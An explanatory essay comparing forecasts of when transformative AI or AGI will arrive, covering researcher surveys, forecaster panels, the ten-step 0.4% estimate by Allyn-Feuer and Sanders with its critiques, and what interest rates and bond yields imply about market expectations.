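# When transformative AI will arrive: the estimates and why they differ

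## What is being forecast, and how far apart the forecasts are

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. People who study AI disagree about when it will arrive. Their estimates, known in the field as "timelines", come from surveys of researchers, panels of practised forecasters, markets, and small groups who build models of AI progress. Such a large change is hard to date precisely, so forecasters usually pick a related milestone that they can check. Most often this is some version of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do.

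The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (2023) ran an essay contest on the probability of AGI by January 1, 2043, and disclosed that its own judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) entered *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, which put the probability at 0.4%. Both worked in AI; Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI.

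AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times since 2016, surveying authors at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio, gives figures from the December 2024 round, which AI Impacts published only in September 2026.

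The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022 and has surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since 2025. Both include superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the latest dates forecast by LEAP.

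The shortest timelines in the table come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) brought the group's dates forward. The main reason was that METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically.

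| Who forecasts | When | Milestone | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 2023 | Transformative AGI | 0.4% by 2043 |
| Contest judges at Open Philanthropy | 2023 | AGI, in the contest's wording | about 10% to 45% by 2043 |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | AGI | 20.5% by 2050 |
| XPT experts | 2022 | AGI | 45.5% by 2050 |
| AI researchers in ESPAI, from Grace and colleagues | autumn 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 50% by 2047 |
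| AI researchers in ESPAI, from Portfolio | December 2024 | High-level machine intelligence | 50% by 2042 |
| LEAP experts, from the Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI, in LEAP's wording | 50% by 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| AI Futures, from Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures, from Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

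The judges' and the two essayists' estimates differ by a factor of at least 25 for the same question and the same date. The researchers of December 2024 gave even odds that machines would beat people at every task by 2042, and such machines seem harder to build than what the contest described. Lifland and colleagues expected AI to outdo human AI researchers within about fourteen months of when they wrote.

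### The milestones

The forecasts differ partly because people are forecasting different events. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called the contest's milestone transformative AGI, meaning AI that people can quickly and affordably train to "perform nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less". They set "roughly human cost" at $25 an hour, which has to cover inference (running the trained model), a robot body where the job needs one, and a share of the cost of training. They chose a generous figure, above what 90% of workers earn, so that their argument would not depend on a technicality about price.

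They were strict in another respect, interpreting the contest to require that the systems already be at work on a large scale by 2043. The contest's definition does not include this condition, which they inferred from the foundation's interest in existential risk. Under this condition, an AI as intelligent as a person that advised governments and wrote best-selling books would not qualify if it needed outsized computing resources.

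High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives once machines, without human help, can do every task better than people who work at it, and at a lower cost. Full automation of labour arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider when the machines would be feasible, whether or not employers adopted them.

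The 2023 respondents gave full automation of labour a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later than their date for HLMI, although the two sound almost alike. For the December 2024 round, Portfolio gives 2098, 56 years later than the date for HLMI. If the table used full automation of labour instead of HLMI, AI researchers would look like some of the most sceptical forecasters in it.

LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile human professional, by 2025 standards, in every primarily non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, at an inference cost of at most five times the cost of equivalent human labour. The panelists forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, which may be later than the day it goes on sale. The definition is worded differently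 in a footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's post, with top human performance as the standard and no cost limit.

A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is defined by its ability in one field, AI research. Lifland and colleagues set the threshold roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the best human specialists at practically every kind of intellectual work, so it could automate all white-collar jobs.

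A SAR alone would leave most of the economy unchanged. It matters to the forecast because its AI research might soon produce TED-AI. The timing is much less certain, and the AI Futures Project warns in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) that the model's translation from research ability to general ability is very rough.

Some people who talk about timelines mean none of these. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, lists other end points in common use, including the first real impact on the physical world and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

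### How to read a forecast

A forecast of this kind is a curve showing, for each year, the probability that the milestone will have happened by then. This cumulative probability never falls from one year to the next. "0.4% by 2043" is a point on one such curve, and "50% by 2047" is a point on another. The median year is the year in which a curve reaches 50%.

Take an invented forecaster, Ana, who sees no chance of AGI before 2030 and then spreads her probability as follows.

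| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in this period | Cumulative probability at its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2030–2039 | 30% | 30% |
| 2040–2049 | 20% | 50% |
| 2050–2059 | 15% | 65% |
| 2060–2069 | 10% | 75% |
| 2070 or later, or never | 25% | – |

Ana's median year for AGI is 2049, but her most likely decade is the 2030s, which has a larger share of her probability than any other decade. Two newspapers could each report one of these as "when Ana expects AGI" and differ by a decade or more. Forecasts of new technology are often lopsided in this way, because the technology cannot arrive earlier than today but can be delayed for a very long time.

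In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, Lifland's own forecast for the full automation of coding had its 10% point in mid-2027, its median in mid-2032 and its 90% point in 2085. The median is five years after the 10% point but more than fifty years before the 90% point. This uneven spread has caused public confusion. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described the group as having built *AI 2027* around the most likely year for AI to take over its own development. When the group later published later dates, its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, pointed out that its timelines were already longer than 2027 when the scenario came out.

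A conditional probability is the chance of one event assuming that another happens. Suppose someone asks Ana for her median year *if* AGI arrives before 2070. She gives AGI a 75% chance of arriving before then, so her median is now the year when her cumulative probability reaches half of that, 37.5%. If she spreads each decade's chance evenly over its years, that year is 2043. Her median is six years earlier, although her opinion has not changed.

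LEAP's 2050 is a median of this sort. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100, and 2050 is the halfway year within that 80%. The chance by 2050 is therefore roughly 40% (0.8 × 0.5), not 50%. The experts also gave 75% by 2065, which becomes about 60% by the same calculation, so the unconditional median falls in the 2050s. These figures are rough because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers. Still, they put the LEAP experts of 2026 close to the XPT experts of 2022, who gave 45.5% by 2050 using a different definition.

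Other forecasts in the table are conditional too. The HLMI dates assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and AI Futures' dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make no such assumption and lower their probability of arrival to account for war, regulation and similar setbacks. This explains little of the gap between their forecast and the others, because their remaining estimates still multiply to about 1.1% without the five steps that cover such setbacks.

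A group's median forecast doesn't show how much its members disagree. If five panelists give median years for AGI of 2029, 2032, 2049, 2090 and 2150, the panel's median is 2049. It would be the same if they had answered 2047, 2048, 2049, 2050 and 2051. But in the first case, two panelists expect AGI within a few years, and two others expect to live most of their lives without it.

The ESPAI dates come from averaging whole curves, which is a different operation. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to the three points. They then take the mean of everyone's curves at each year:

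F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Here Fᵢ(t) is respondent i's probability that the milestone has happened by year t, F(t) is the average across respondents, and the headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. A minority who give very early dates can raise F(t) considerably in the early years. The 2023 curve for HLMI passes 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The 2023 round also had a narrower confidence interval than the 2022 round. Grace and colleagues attribute this to the larger sample, which gave a more precise estimate of the average, and not to greater agreement among respondents.

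The spread in a forecast can reflect either one person's uncertainty or disagreement between people. LEAP's 25% and 75% dates, 2039 and 2065 (again conditional on arrival before 2100), describe how unsure a typical expert is. The contest judges' range of 10% to 45% shows how much their estimates differed, but not how confident each judge was. People can also disagree after seeing the same new evidence. After METR's report, Lifland and his co-authors all thought a SAR was likely in 2027, while thezvi put the probability under 50%, "but not so far under".

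For reasons like these, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends against quoting a median year alone. It summarizes the survey as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible. This is probably a more faithful summary than "2047", although it merges two questions that the respondents answered very differently.

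### What goes into a forecast

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders sort the requirements for transformative AI into three kinds, a classification that is useful even to people who reject their estimates. Software factors are the ideas and training methods that AI still lacks, and how much computation the finished system needs for a given task. Hardware factors are the price of that computation, the supply of chips and electricity, and robots for physical work. Sociopolitical factors are decisions and disasters that could delay progress, such as regulation, war, pandemics and economic depressions.

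Forecasters also differ in how they arrive at a date. The simplest method is to ask people, as ESPAI, XPT and LEAP do, and combine the answers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list ten things that must all happen, estimate the chance of each given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the chances together. The AI Futures Project mostly extrapolates trends, measuring how fast some quantity has grown and working out when it will reach the level that the milestone requires. The quantity can be the length of the tasks that AI completes, or the revenue of AI companies. The project notes that revenue at the leading AI companies, at about $20 billion a year, would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031 if it kept growing 4.1-fold annually, though it grants that every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off. Other forecasters infer a date from market prices, reasoning that traders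 who expected an economic upheaval soon would already be betting on it.

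## The case that arrival by 2043 is very unlikely

### The two contests

The Open Philanthropy contest followed an earlier competition that also concerned the chance of AGI by 2043. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that tested its assumptions about AI. Nick Beckstead, who wrote the announcement, gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by January 1, 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100. Anyone whose analysis moved the 2043 figure down to 10% or up to 45% would win $500,000. The prize rose to $1.5 million for moving it below 3% or above 75%.

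Beckstead called these numbers fair betting odds and said he had blended several intuitive models to reach them. One was another researcher's general prior, which gave AGI an 8% chance by 2036 without considering the details of the technology. He also expected hardware and algorithms to keep improving for some decades. He was extremely unsure how much computation AGI would need, and his range went from the amount a brain uses to a few factors of ten less than evolution used. His announcement included the $25-an-hour price that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders later adopted, but he would also have counted AI that changed the economy just as profoundly without doing every job.

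FTX filed for bankruptcy that autumn, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead warned entrants that they would probably never receive the money. Open Philanthropy revived the idea in March 2023 with much smaller prizes. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, hoped the contest would encourage people who had started essays for the Future Fund to publish them.

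Entrants could write about the probability of AGI by 2043 or, assuming AGI arrives by 2070, the probability that humanity loses control of it and suffers an existential catastrophe. Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 to six winners. An anonymous panel of its employees judged the entries, giving two-thirds of the weight to considerations that changed the judges' beliefs and one-third to clearer concepts. The judges' starting estimates of the probability of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%, the same range as the Future Fund's $500,000 thresholds.

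The contest drew 135 entries. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023), published that September, lists six winning essays. They leaned towards scepticism, with titles such as *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* and *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. Five were about the risk from AI, and only one, which drew its evidence from interest rates, was about when transformative AI will arrive. Open Philanthropy also gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its XPT report, which Open Philanthropy considered the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

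Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did not win a prize. This is only weak evidence against their argument, because Schukraft acknowledged that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners. He also told a reader that the winning essays had not changed the judges' views very much.

### Ten steps to 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected stunning advances in AI within twenty years, and Sanders thought AGI by 2043 was much more likely than *transformative* AGI by then. They doubted that AI would go from being brilliant but expensive, or cheap but uneven, to doing nearly all human work for less than $25 an hour by 2043. They wanted a method that would highlight the many possible futures in which people get most of the way there by that date, but not all the way.

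Multiplying conditional probabilities does this, because a future counts only if all ten events, E₁ to E₁₀, happen in it:

P(all ten) = P(E₁) × P(E₂ given E₁) × … × P(E₁₀ given E₁ to E₉)

The table gives the probabilities from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, with the product after each step.

| Step | Probability | Product so far | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% | Twenty years is short, and AI scientists have often been overconfident about the pace of progress. |
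| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% | Some skills take practice in the real world, which is slow however many computers one has. |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% | Judging by the brain, they think efficiency has to improve by at least five orders of magnitude. |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% | Existing robot bodies are not good enough for most physical jobs. |
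| Companies massively expand chip and power production | 46% | 1.1% | They would have to build chip factories and power plants far faster than they did in 2023. |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% | Governments are more likely to intervene in a world that is close to transformative AGI. |
| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.67% | Systems short of the milestone could do something that holds up further progress. |
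| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% | An invasion of Taiwan would sharply cut the supply of advanced chips for years. |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% | AI progress lowers the risk from natural pandemics but raises the risk from engineered ones. |
| Depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% | A severe depression has about a 10% chance of happening in twenty years, and it could cut investment. |

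The combined probability is low because all ten steps must happen within the same twenty years. No step looks hopeless on its own. Seven have a probability of 60% or higher, and only the running-cost step is below 40%.

The last five figures are easy to misread. The 70% for war, for example, is the chance that no war delays transformative AGI past 2043, which is higher than the chance of avoiding a severe war. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war starting by 2042 at 40%, but they expected that some such wars wouldn't cause that delay.

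The short period also means that a delay in one step leaves less time for the others. If researchers found the right algorithms only in 2038, they would have four or five years to train systems for nearly every human job, including jobs that a machine has to practise in the physical world. A war that held up chip production for five years would matter little if everything else was ready in 2030, but it would push arrival past 2043 if everything else was ready only in 2041. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that transformative AGI, if it came by 2043, would most likely come near the end of the period, so they expected little spare time to make up for a delay.

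Their forecast rises steeply after 2043. The essay gave transformative AGI a 41% chance by 2100, and Sanders guessed about 3% by 2053 "without much thought". He pictured an S-shaped curve, in which arrival is very unlikely at first, then much more likely, and then less likely in each further year, because a long wait suggests that some ingredient is still missing. Beckstead's figure was fifty times theirs for 2043 but only about one and a half times theirs for 2100.

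### Where the pessimism comes from

The ten steps fall into three groups: software, hardware and derailments. One can test how much each group affects the final estimate by setting all its steps to 100% and leaving the other probabilities unchanged.

| Group | Combined probability | How much it lowers the total | Total if the whole group were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (algorithms, fast learning) | 24% | 4-fold | 1.7% |
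| Hardware (running cost, robots, chips and power) | 4.4% | 23-fold | 9% |
| Derailments (all five) | 38% | 2.7-fold | 1.1% |

Hardware accounts for most of the pessimism. The running-cost step alone lowers the total sixfold, more than the two software steps combined and more than the five derailments combined. Even if the software were certain to arrive and no war, law or other disruption would delay it, the remaining estimates would multiply to only 4.4%, less than half the estimate of the most sceptical Open Philanthropy judge. So anyone who puts the probability at 10% or more must disagree with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders about hardware or reject their list of steps.

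The essay's running-cost figure depends heavily on how much computation the brain does. One reader who tried an interactive version of the model found that the result was surprisingly sensitive to the chance that AGI needs less than a thousandth of the brain's computation. In reply to another critic, Sanders said he could easily be persuaded to lower the estimate of the brain's computation somewhat. He thought that lowering it ten- to a hundredfold would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the running-cost step. Raising that step from 16% to between 26% and 36% would bring the total to only 0.6% to 0.9%.

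Small differences at every step have a larger effect. If all ten probabilities were equal, each would have to be about 58% for the product to be 0.4%, 79% for it to be 10%, and 92% for it to be 45%, the top of the judges' range. It's hard to say from experience whether an unprecedented technological step has a 58% or a 79% chance of happening within twenty years, yet that difference across ten steps changes the answer 25-fold.

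### Is it fair to multiply?

The essay drew more than ninety comments on the online effective altruism forum where its authors had posted it. Several critics thought it committed what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. One can make almost any event look improbable, even one that has happened, by dividing it into enough stages and giving each a moderate probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had anticipated this objection and acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low result.

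Multiplying the probabilities is valid in itself, even when the events are dependent, provided each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. One commenter was therefore wrong to object that the formula above requires independent events. Another reader pointed out that businesses often use this method to estimate how many website visitors will become customers, and do better than when they guess the total directly.

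Conditional estimates are difficult, though, and forecasters can easily give unconditional ones by mistake. Suppose computation has a 50% chance of becoming cheap, and a large expansion of chip production has a 90% chance if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The expansion then has a 50% chance overall. Multiplying the two overall figures gives 25%, but the chance that both happen is 45% (0.5 × 0.9). An error of this size at each of ten steps would make the result worthless.

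Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had made this adjustment. Their 46% for chips and power, for example, was much higher than it would have been if they had not assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded. They also assumed that chips would be very cheap and efficient by 2023 standards. Some adjustments lowered the overall probability, because they thought war and regulation posed a greater risk in a world on the way to transformative AGI.

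Some of the critics' examples still seem right. One critic pointed out that if companies had massively expanded chip production, an invasion of Taiwan would probably matter much less than it would have in 2023, because Taiwan itself would matter less. Sanders called this a great criticism and said the paper's figure for war might be too pessimistic, because it was anchored to the existing distribution of factories. The same critic argued that strict regulation would also slow down algorithms and hardware, so a world in which those had succeeded was likely to have less regulation. Sanders clarified that the first five probabilities describe a world without derailments, and the last five describe the chance of staying on course in such a world. This makes the multiplication coherent, but "conditional on prior steps" doesn't have quite its usual meaning for the derailments, because the earlier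 events need not have happened yet.

Disasters can also cause one another. A reader noted that the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War were hardly independent. If disasters cluster, more futures escape all of them. In the extreme case, every derailment would fall within the same 30% of futures, and the chance of avoiding them all would be 70% instead of 38%. That would raise the total only to 0.74%, so this objection alone would still leave arrival by 2043 very unlikely.

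### Other routes to the same result

A different objection is that some of the ten events may not be necessary. One critic compared the essay's method to a mistake about the sum of five random quantities, each following a bell curve. Each quantity has an even chance of being above its own average, so a careless forecaster might multiply five halves and conclude that the sum has a 1 in 32 chance of being above average. The correct answer is 1 in 2, because a high value for one quantity can make up for a low value for another. Using conditional probabilities doesn't fix the mistake, because 1 in 32 is the chance that all five quantities are above average, which isn't necessary for the sum to be above average.

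AI has such trade-offs. Better algorithms need less computation for the same task, so companies have to make fewer chips. More capable AI can also manage with clumsier robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that their steps did not assume a particular algorithm or design. They said their only firm assumption was that transformative AGI by 2043 would almost certainly run on electrically powered silicon chips from expensive factories. Their 16% for running costs was an average over a wide range of possible computing needs, some far below the brain's. The critic accepted that this covered much of the trade-off between algorithms and computation, but could not see what the separate 60% for algorithms then measured. Sanders explained that it was the chance of having algorithms that could learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computation.

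The fast-learning step is the clearest case of an event that may be unnecessary. People learn most physical skills in less than ten years, so an AGI that existed in 2030 and learned no faster than a person could still be ready by 2043. Sanders agreed that slow learning would not be an obstacle if AGI already existed, but said it became a greater one the later AGI arrived. The learning only has to finish in time, whether because AGI is invented early or because it learns fast, and it isn't obvious that the 40% gives enough weight to early invention.

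The critic also suspected that the essay counted the same evidence more than once. The essay cited the slow progress of self-driving cars as a sign that algorithms were inadequate, and again as a sign that learning in the real world is slow. By its own estimates of the brain's computing power, the computers in those cars were also far too weak to match a human driver. If any one of these explanations is enough to account for the slow progress, the cars provide little evidence for the others.

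Several commenters noticed that the list has five ways for outside events to delay AI and none for outside events to speed it up. A threatened government might start a crash programme, for example. One proposed a more symmetrical calculation:

P = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)r

Here p is the chance that transformative AGI arrives by 2043 if nothing extreme happens, d is the chance that an extreme event derails it if it was otherwise on course, and r is the chance that an extreme event brings it about in time if it would otherwise be late. The essay's figures give p = 1.1% and d = 62%, and in effect r = 0. If r were 2%, a value chosen only for illustration, P, the overall chance of arrival by 2043, would be about 2.4%, six times the published estimate. Sanders replied that they had not allocated any probability to such scenarios, and that doing so was very reasonable and would give much higher numbers.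 This is perhaps the most important concession in the exchange, because when a forecast is as low as 0.4%, even an unlikely route that was left out can add more to the total than everything on the list.

The same applies to the chance that the whole framework is mistaken. If a reader is 95% confident in the ten-step model and would otherwise accept Beckstead's 20%, the combined estimate is 1.4% (0.95 × 0.4% + 0.05 × 20%), more than three times the model's own result. When a commenter raised model error, Sanders replied that the 0.4% already reflected their uncertainty. It does reflect their uncertainty about each step, but the ten numbers don't account for the chance that they chose the wrong steps.

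These objections make 0.4% look too low as an overall estimate, but the corrections worked out so far raise it only to a few percent. One critic said he didn't much care whether the answer was 1% or 3%, but did care whether it was 3%, 30% or 60%. He thought the larger difference depended on software and hardware, which looked to him like parts of a single trend.

### Reworking the product

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to substitute their own probabilities and predicted that they would struggle to get above 10%. The table shows two attempts. The middle row is an invented set of higher values for someone fairly optimistic about every step: 85% for algorithms, 80% for fast learning, 50% for running costs, 75% for robots, 75% for chips and power, 80% for regulation, 95% for AI-caused delay, 85% for war, 95% for pandemics and 98% for depression.

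| Set of values | Software | Hardware | Derailments | Total by 2043 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 24% | 4.4% | 38% | 0.4% |
| Illustrative higher values | 68% | 28% | 60% | 11.5% |
| A critic's view, with four steps taken as certain | 100% | 60% | 38% | 23% |

The optimist's estimate is only just inside the judges' range, despite more than tripling the probability for running costs and giving every other step at least 75%. The prediction therefore holds fairly well for people who accept the ten steps.

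The last row comes from a critic who thought in 2023 that several steps were already complete or unnecessary. He wrote that people probably already had the algorithms and enough chips, that AI learned faster than humans, and that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote text for much less than $25 an hour. Setting those four steps to 100% and keeping the essay's figures for robots and derailments gives 23%. If "probably" means 90% for each of the four, the total is 15%.

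Sanders didn't accept the premises. He replied that AGI won't necessarily learn everything faster than people just because some models learn some things faster, and that self-driving cars were taking much longer than teenagers to learn to drive. The price of GPT-4's text is also poor evidence of what it would cost to run a system that can do the jobs in question, because GPT-4 could not do most of them. Still, the critic got to 23% just by believing that the technology was much closer, without disputing any of the derailment figures.

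This difference probably arose because the two sides disagreed about how much AI would speed up its own development, which Sanders suggested was his main disagreement with the critics. If researchers build AI systems that do much of their research, algorithms, chip design and robots could all improve together, and the later steps would become much more likely once the early ones had succeeded. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed some acceleration of this kind, but they expected money, computing power and the time that experiments take to keep limiting researchers.

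Neither author appears to have published a revised figure. Sanders' forum profile still lists him at OpenAI, and in the comments shown there he defends the original estimate without updating it. Treating both software steps as accomplished raises the essay's total to only 1.7% if the other eight numbers stay the same. But someone who believes both steps are accomplished should probably change those numbers too. If the software is ready well before 2043, companies have more years to reduce costs and build factories, and a war or depression that delays them by a few years is less likely to push arrival past 2043.

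## The case from markets, past technologies and slow adoption

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had to estimate the likelihood of ten technical and political developments. Other arguments for a late arrival require much less knowledge of how AI works. They rely on what investors seem to expect, how long people have been trying to build AGI, and how slowly earlier technologies spread through the economy.

### What interest rates imply

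In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published *AGI and the EMH*, the essay on interest rates that later won a prize in Open Philanthropy's contest. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect all public information. *AGI and the EMH* argued that people who expect transformative AI soon have little reason to save, whether they think it will make everyone rich or kill everyone. If people save less, there is less money to lend, so real interest rates (rates minus inflation) should be high.

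The argument starts from someone deciding whether to spend a dollar now or lend it for a year. Lending returns 1 + r dollars after inflation, where r is the real interest rate. Each of those dollars is worth less to her than a dollar today, partly because she is impatient and might not live to spend it. The discount rate ρ covers both. If her consumption grows at a rate g, she will also be richer next year, so an extra dollar will matter less to her. The parameter θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer (Chow and colleagues write it as σ). She is indifferent between spending and lending when

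1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^θ

For small rates this is approximately

r = ρ + θg

With ρ at 1%, θ at 1 and growth at 2%, the real rate is 3%. If everyone were certain that AI would raise growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. The risk of extinction raises ρ. Someone who sees a 50% chance that humanity dies out next year sees only a 50% chance of having to repay a loan, so she would be willing to borrow even at an interest rate of 100%.

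Real rates were far below those levels. The US government's 30-year inflation-linked bonds yielded 1.6% at the end of 2022 and an average of 0.7% over that year. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year bond with a real yield of −2.4%.

Chow and colleagues also calculated how less confident forecasts would affect interest rates. In their model, the economy grows by 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives. There is then a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% a year. The table shows how much each forecast adds to the 30-year real interest rate.

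| Forecast of transformative AI | Percentage points added to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

Raising the chance of extinction from 0% to 100% moves the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, because people save less whether they expect extinction or abundance. The model's predictions are also too high, since it gives 2.8% even when transformative AI has no chance of arriving. Chow and colleagues therefore relied on the differences between predicted rates. They concluded that investors thought transformative AI was very unlikely to arrive within ten years, and probably thought it unlikely within thirty. If investors were wrong, anyone who knew better could make a great deal of money.

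The theory has some historical support. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds tended to come before faster growth. But the data cover only a few decades and the periods overlap, so there is much less evidence than the number of points on the graphs suggests. Evidence on extinction is scarcer still, so Chow and colleagues had to use studies of individuals' risk of death. In Malawi, for example, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy.

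### The rise in yields since then

Real yields have since roughly doubled. According to *US-Anleihen* (2026), an article on the German financial site aktiencheck.de, the 30-year real yield was 3.19% on November 23, 2026, and the 10-year yield was 2.78%. Four days earlier, the Treasury had sold 10-year inflation-linked bonds at the highest real yield of any such auction since July 2002.

If expectations about AI had caused the whole rise of 1.6 percentage points in the 30-year yield, the table would imply that investors saw a 20% to 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043. That range is probably far too high. Real yields also rose by two points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attributed to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. Similar causes contributed in 2026. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) attributes that year's increase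 mostly to an inflation shock. When the 10-year real yield rose by a quarter of a point in four trading days in November, another *US-Anleihen* article (2026) linked the rise to expectations that the Federal Reserve would raise rates.

AI is also affecting yields through borrowing, whether or not investors expect explosive growth. AI companies are borrowing huge sums for data centres and competing with governments for the same lenders. Analysts quoted in Reuters' *Bond selloff is likely amplified by obscure economic rate* (2026) said this investment and government debt are likely reasons the interest rate that keeps the economy stable has risen.

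Strategists at the bank ING tried to separate these causes. They estimate that AI accounts for about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields, and that roughly 70% of AI's share comes from hopes of higher productivity and growth, according to Financial Express' *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge*. It is a stretch to apply these fractions to the whole rise since 2022, but doing so implies that growth expectations due to AI added about 0.2 percentage points. In the model of Chow and colleagues, even a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would add more than twice that.

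### Bond yields when new models come out

A more direct test is to see what happens to yields when investors learn something about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studied US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if the releases made investors expect explosive growth or extinction.

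Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates. After adjusting for the number of bonds tested, a result this extreme would occur by chance about 4% of the time for windows of 15 trading days on either side of a release. For 30-day windows the figure was 13%, which is weak evidence. They also found that yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which the median forecast date for AGI on the website Metaculus moved earlier.

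In a standard model, the average fall means that investors expect annual consumption growth to be about 0.05 percentage points lower, or that they put the annual probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, about 0.1 percentage points lower. Faster AI progress than expected would be a strange reason for investors to expect slower growth. They might have become less worried about extinction, but Andrews and Farboodi could not determine which explanation was right.

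Other economists think the standard model leaves something out. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper in which Caleb Maresca models an economy of unequal households. In his model, transformative AI raises growth from 2% to 11%, yet the interest rate on safe assets falls to almost zero. This can happen if the gains go mainly to people who own shares, while the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to be worse off. Kung, Lustig and Paron suggest instead, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, that productivity growth makes government bonds more attractive by improving the government's finances.

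Chow and colleagues argued in 2023 that inequality would only dampen the effect, because the wealthy count for more in setting asset prices and 30% growth would almost certainly benefit everyone. Maresca's growth rate is lower, so the two claims may both be right. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) found that yields rose around releases of models that anyone can download and fell around releases of models that companies kept to themselves. A rule that depends on who captures the profits is much harder to use for dating AGI. It weakens both the inference from low rates to long timelines and any inference from the high rates of 2026 to short ones.

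### Could investors profit from knowing better?

The efficient market hypothesis depends on informed people trading until prices are right. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes that they would do so for transformative AI. An investor who bets on transformative AI has to tie up her money until it arrives, and by then she is either dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. She would do better to spend more now, but one person's spending is too small to move interest rates. A commenter on Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* pointed out that no analyst is paid to work out whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 10%.

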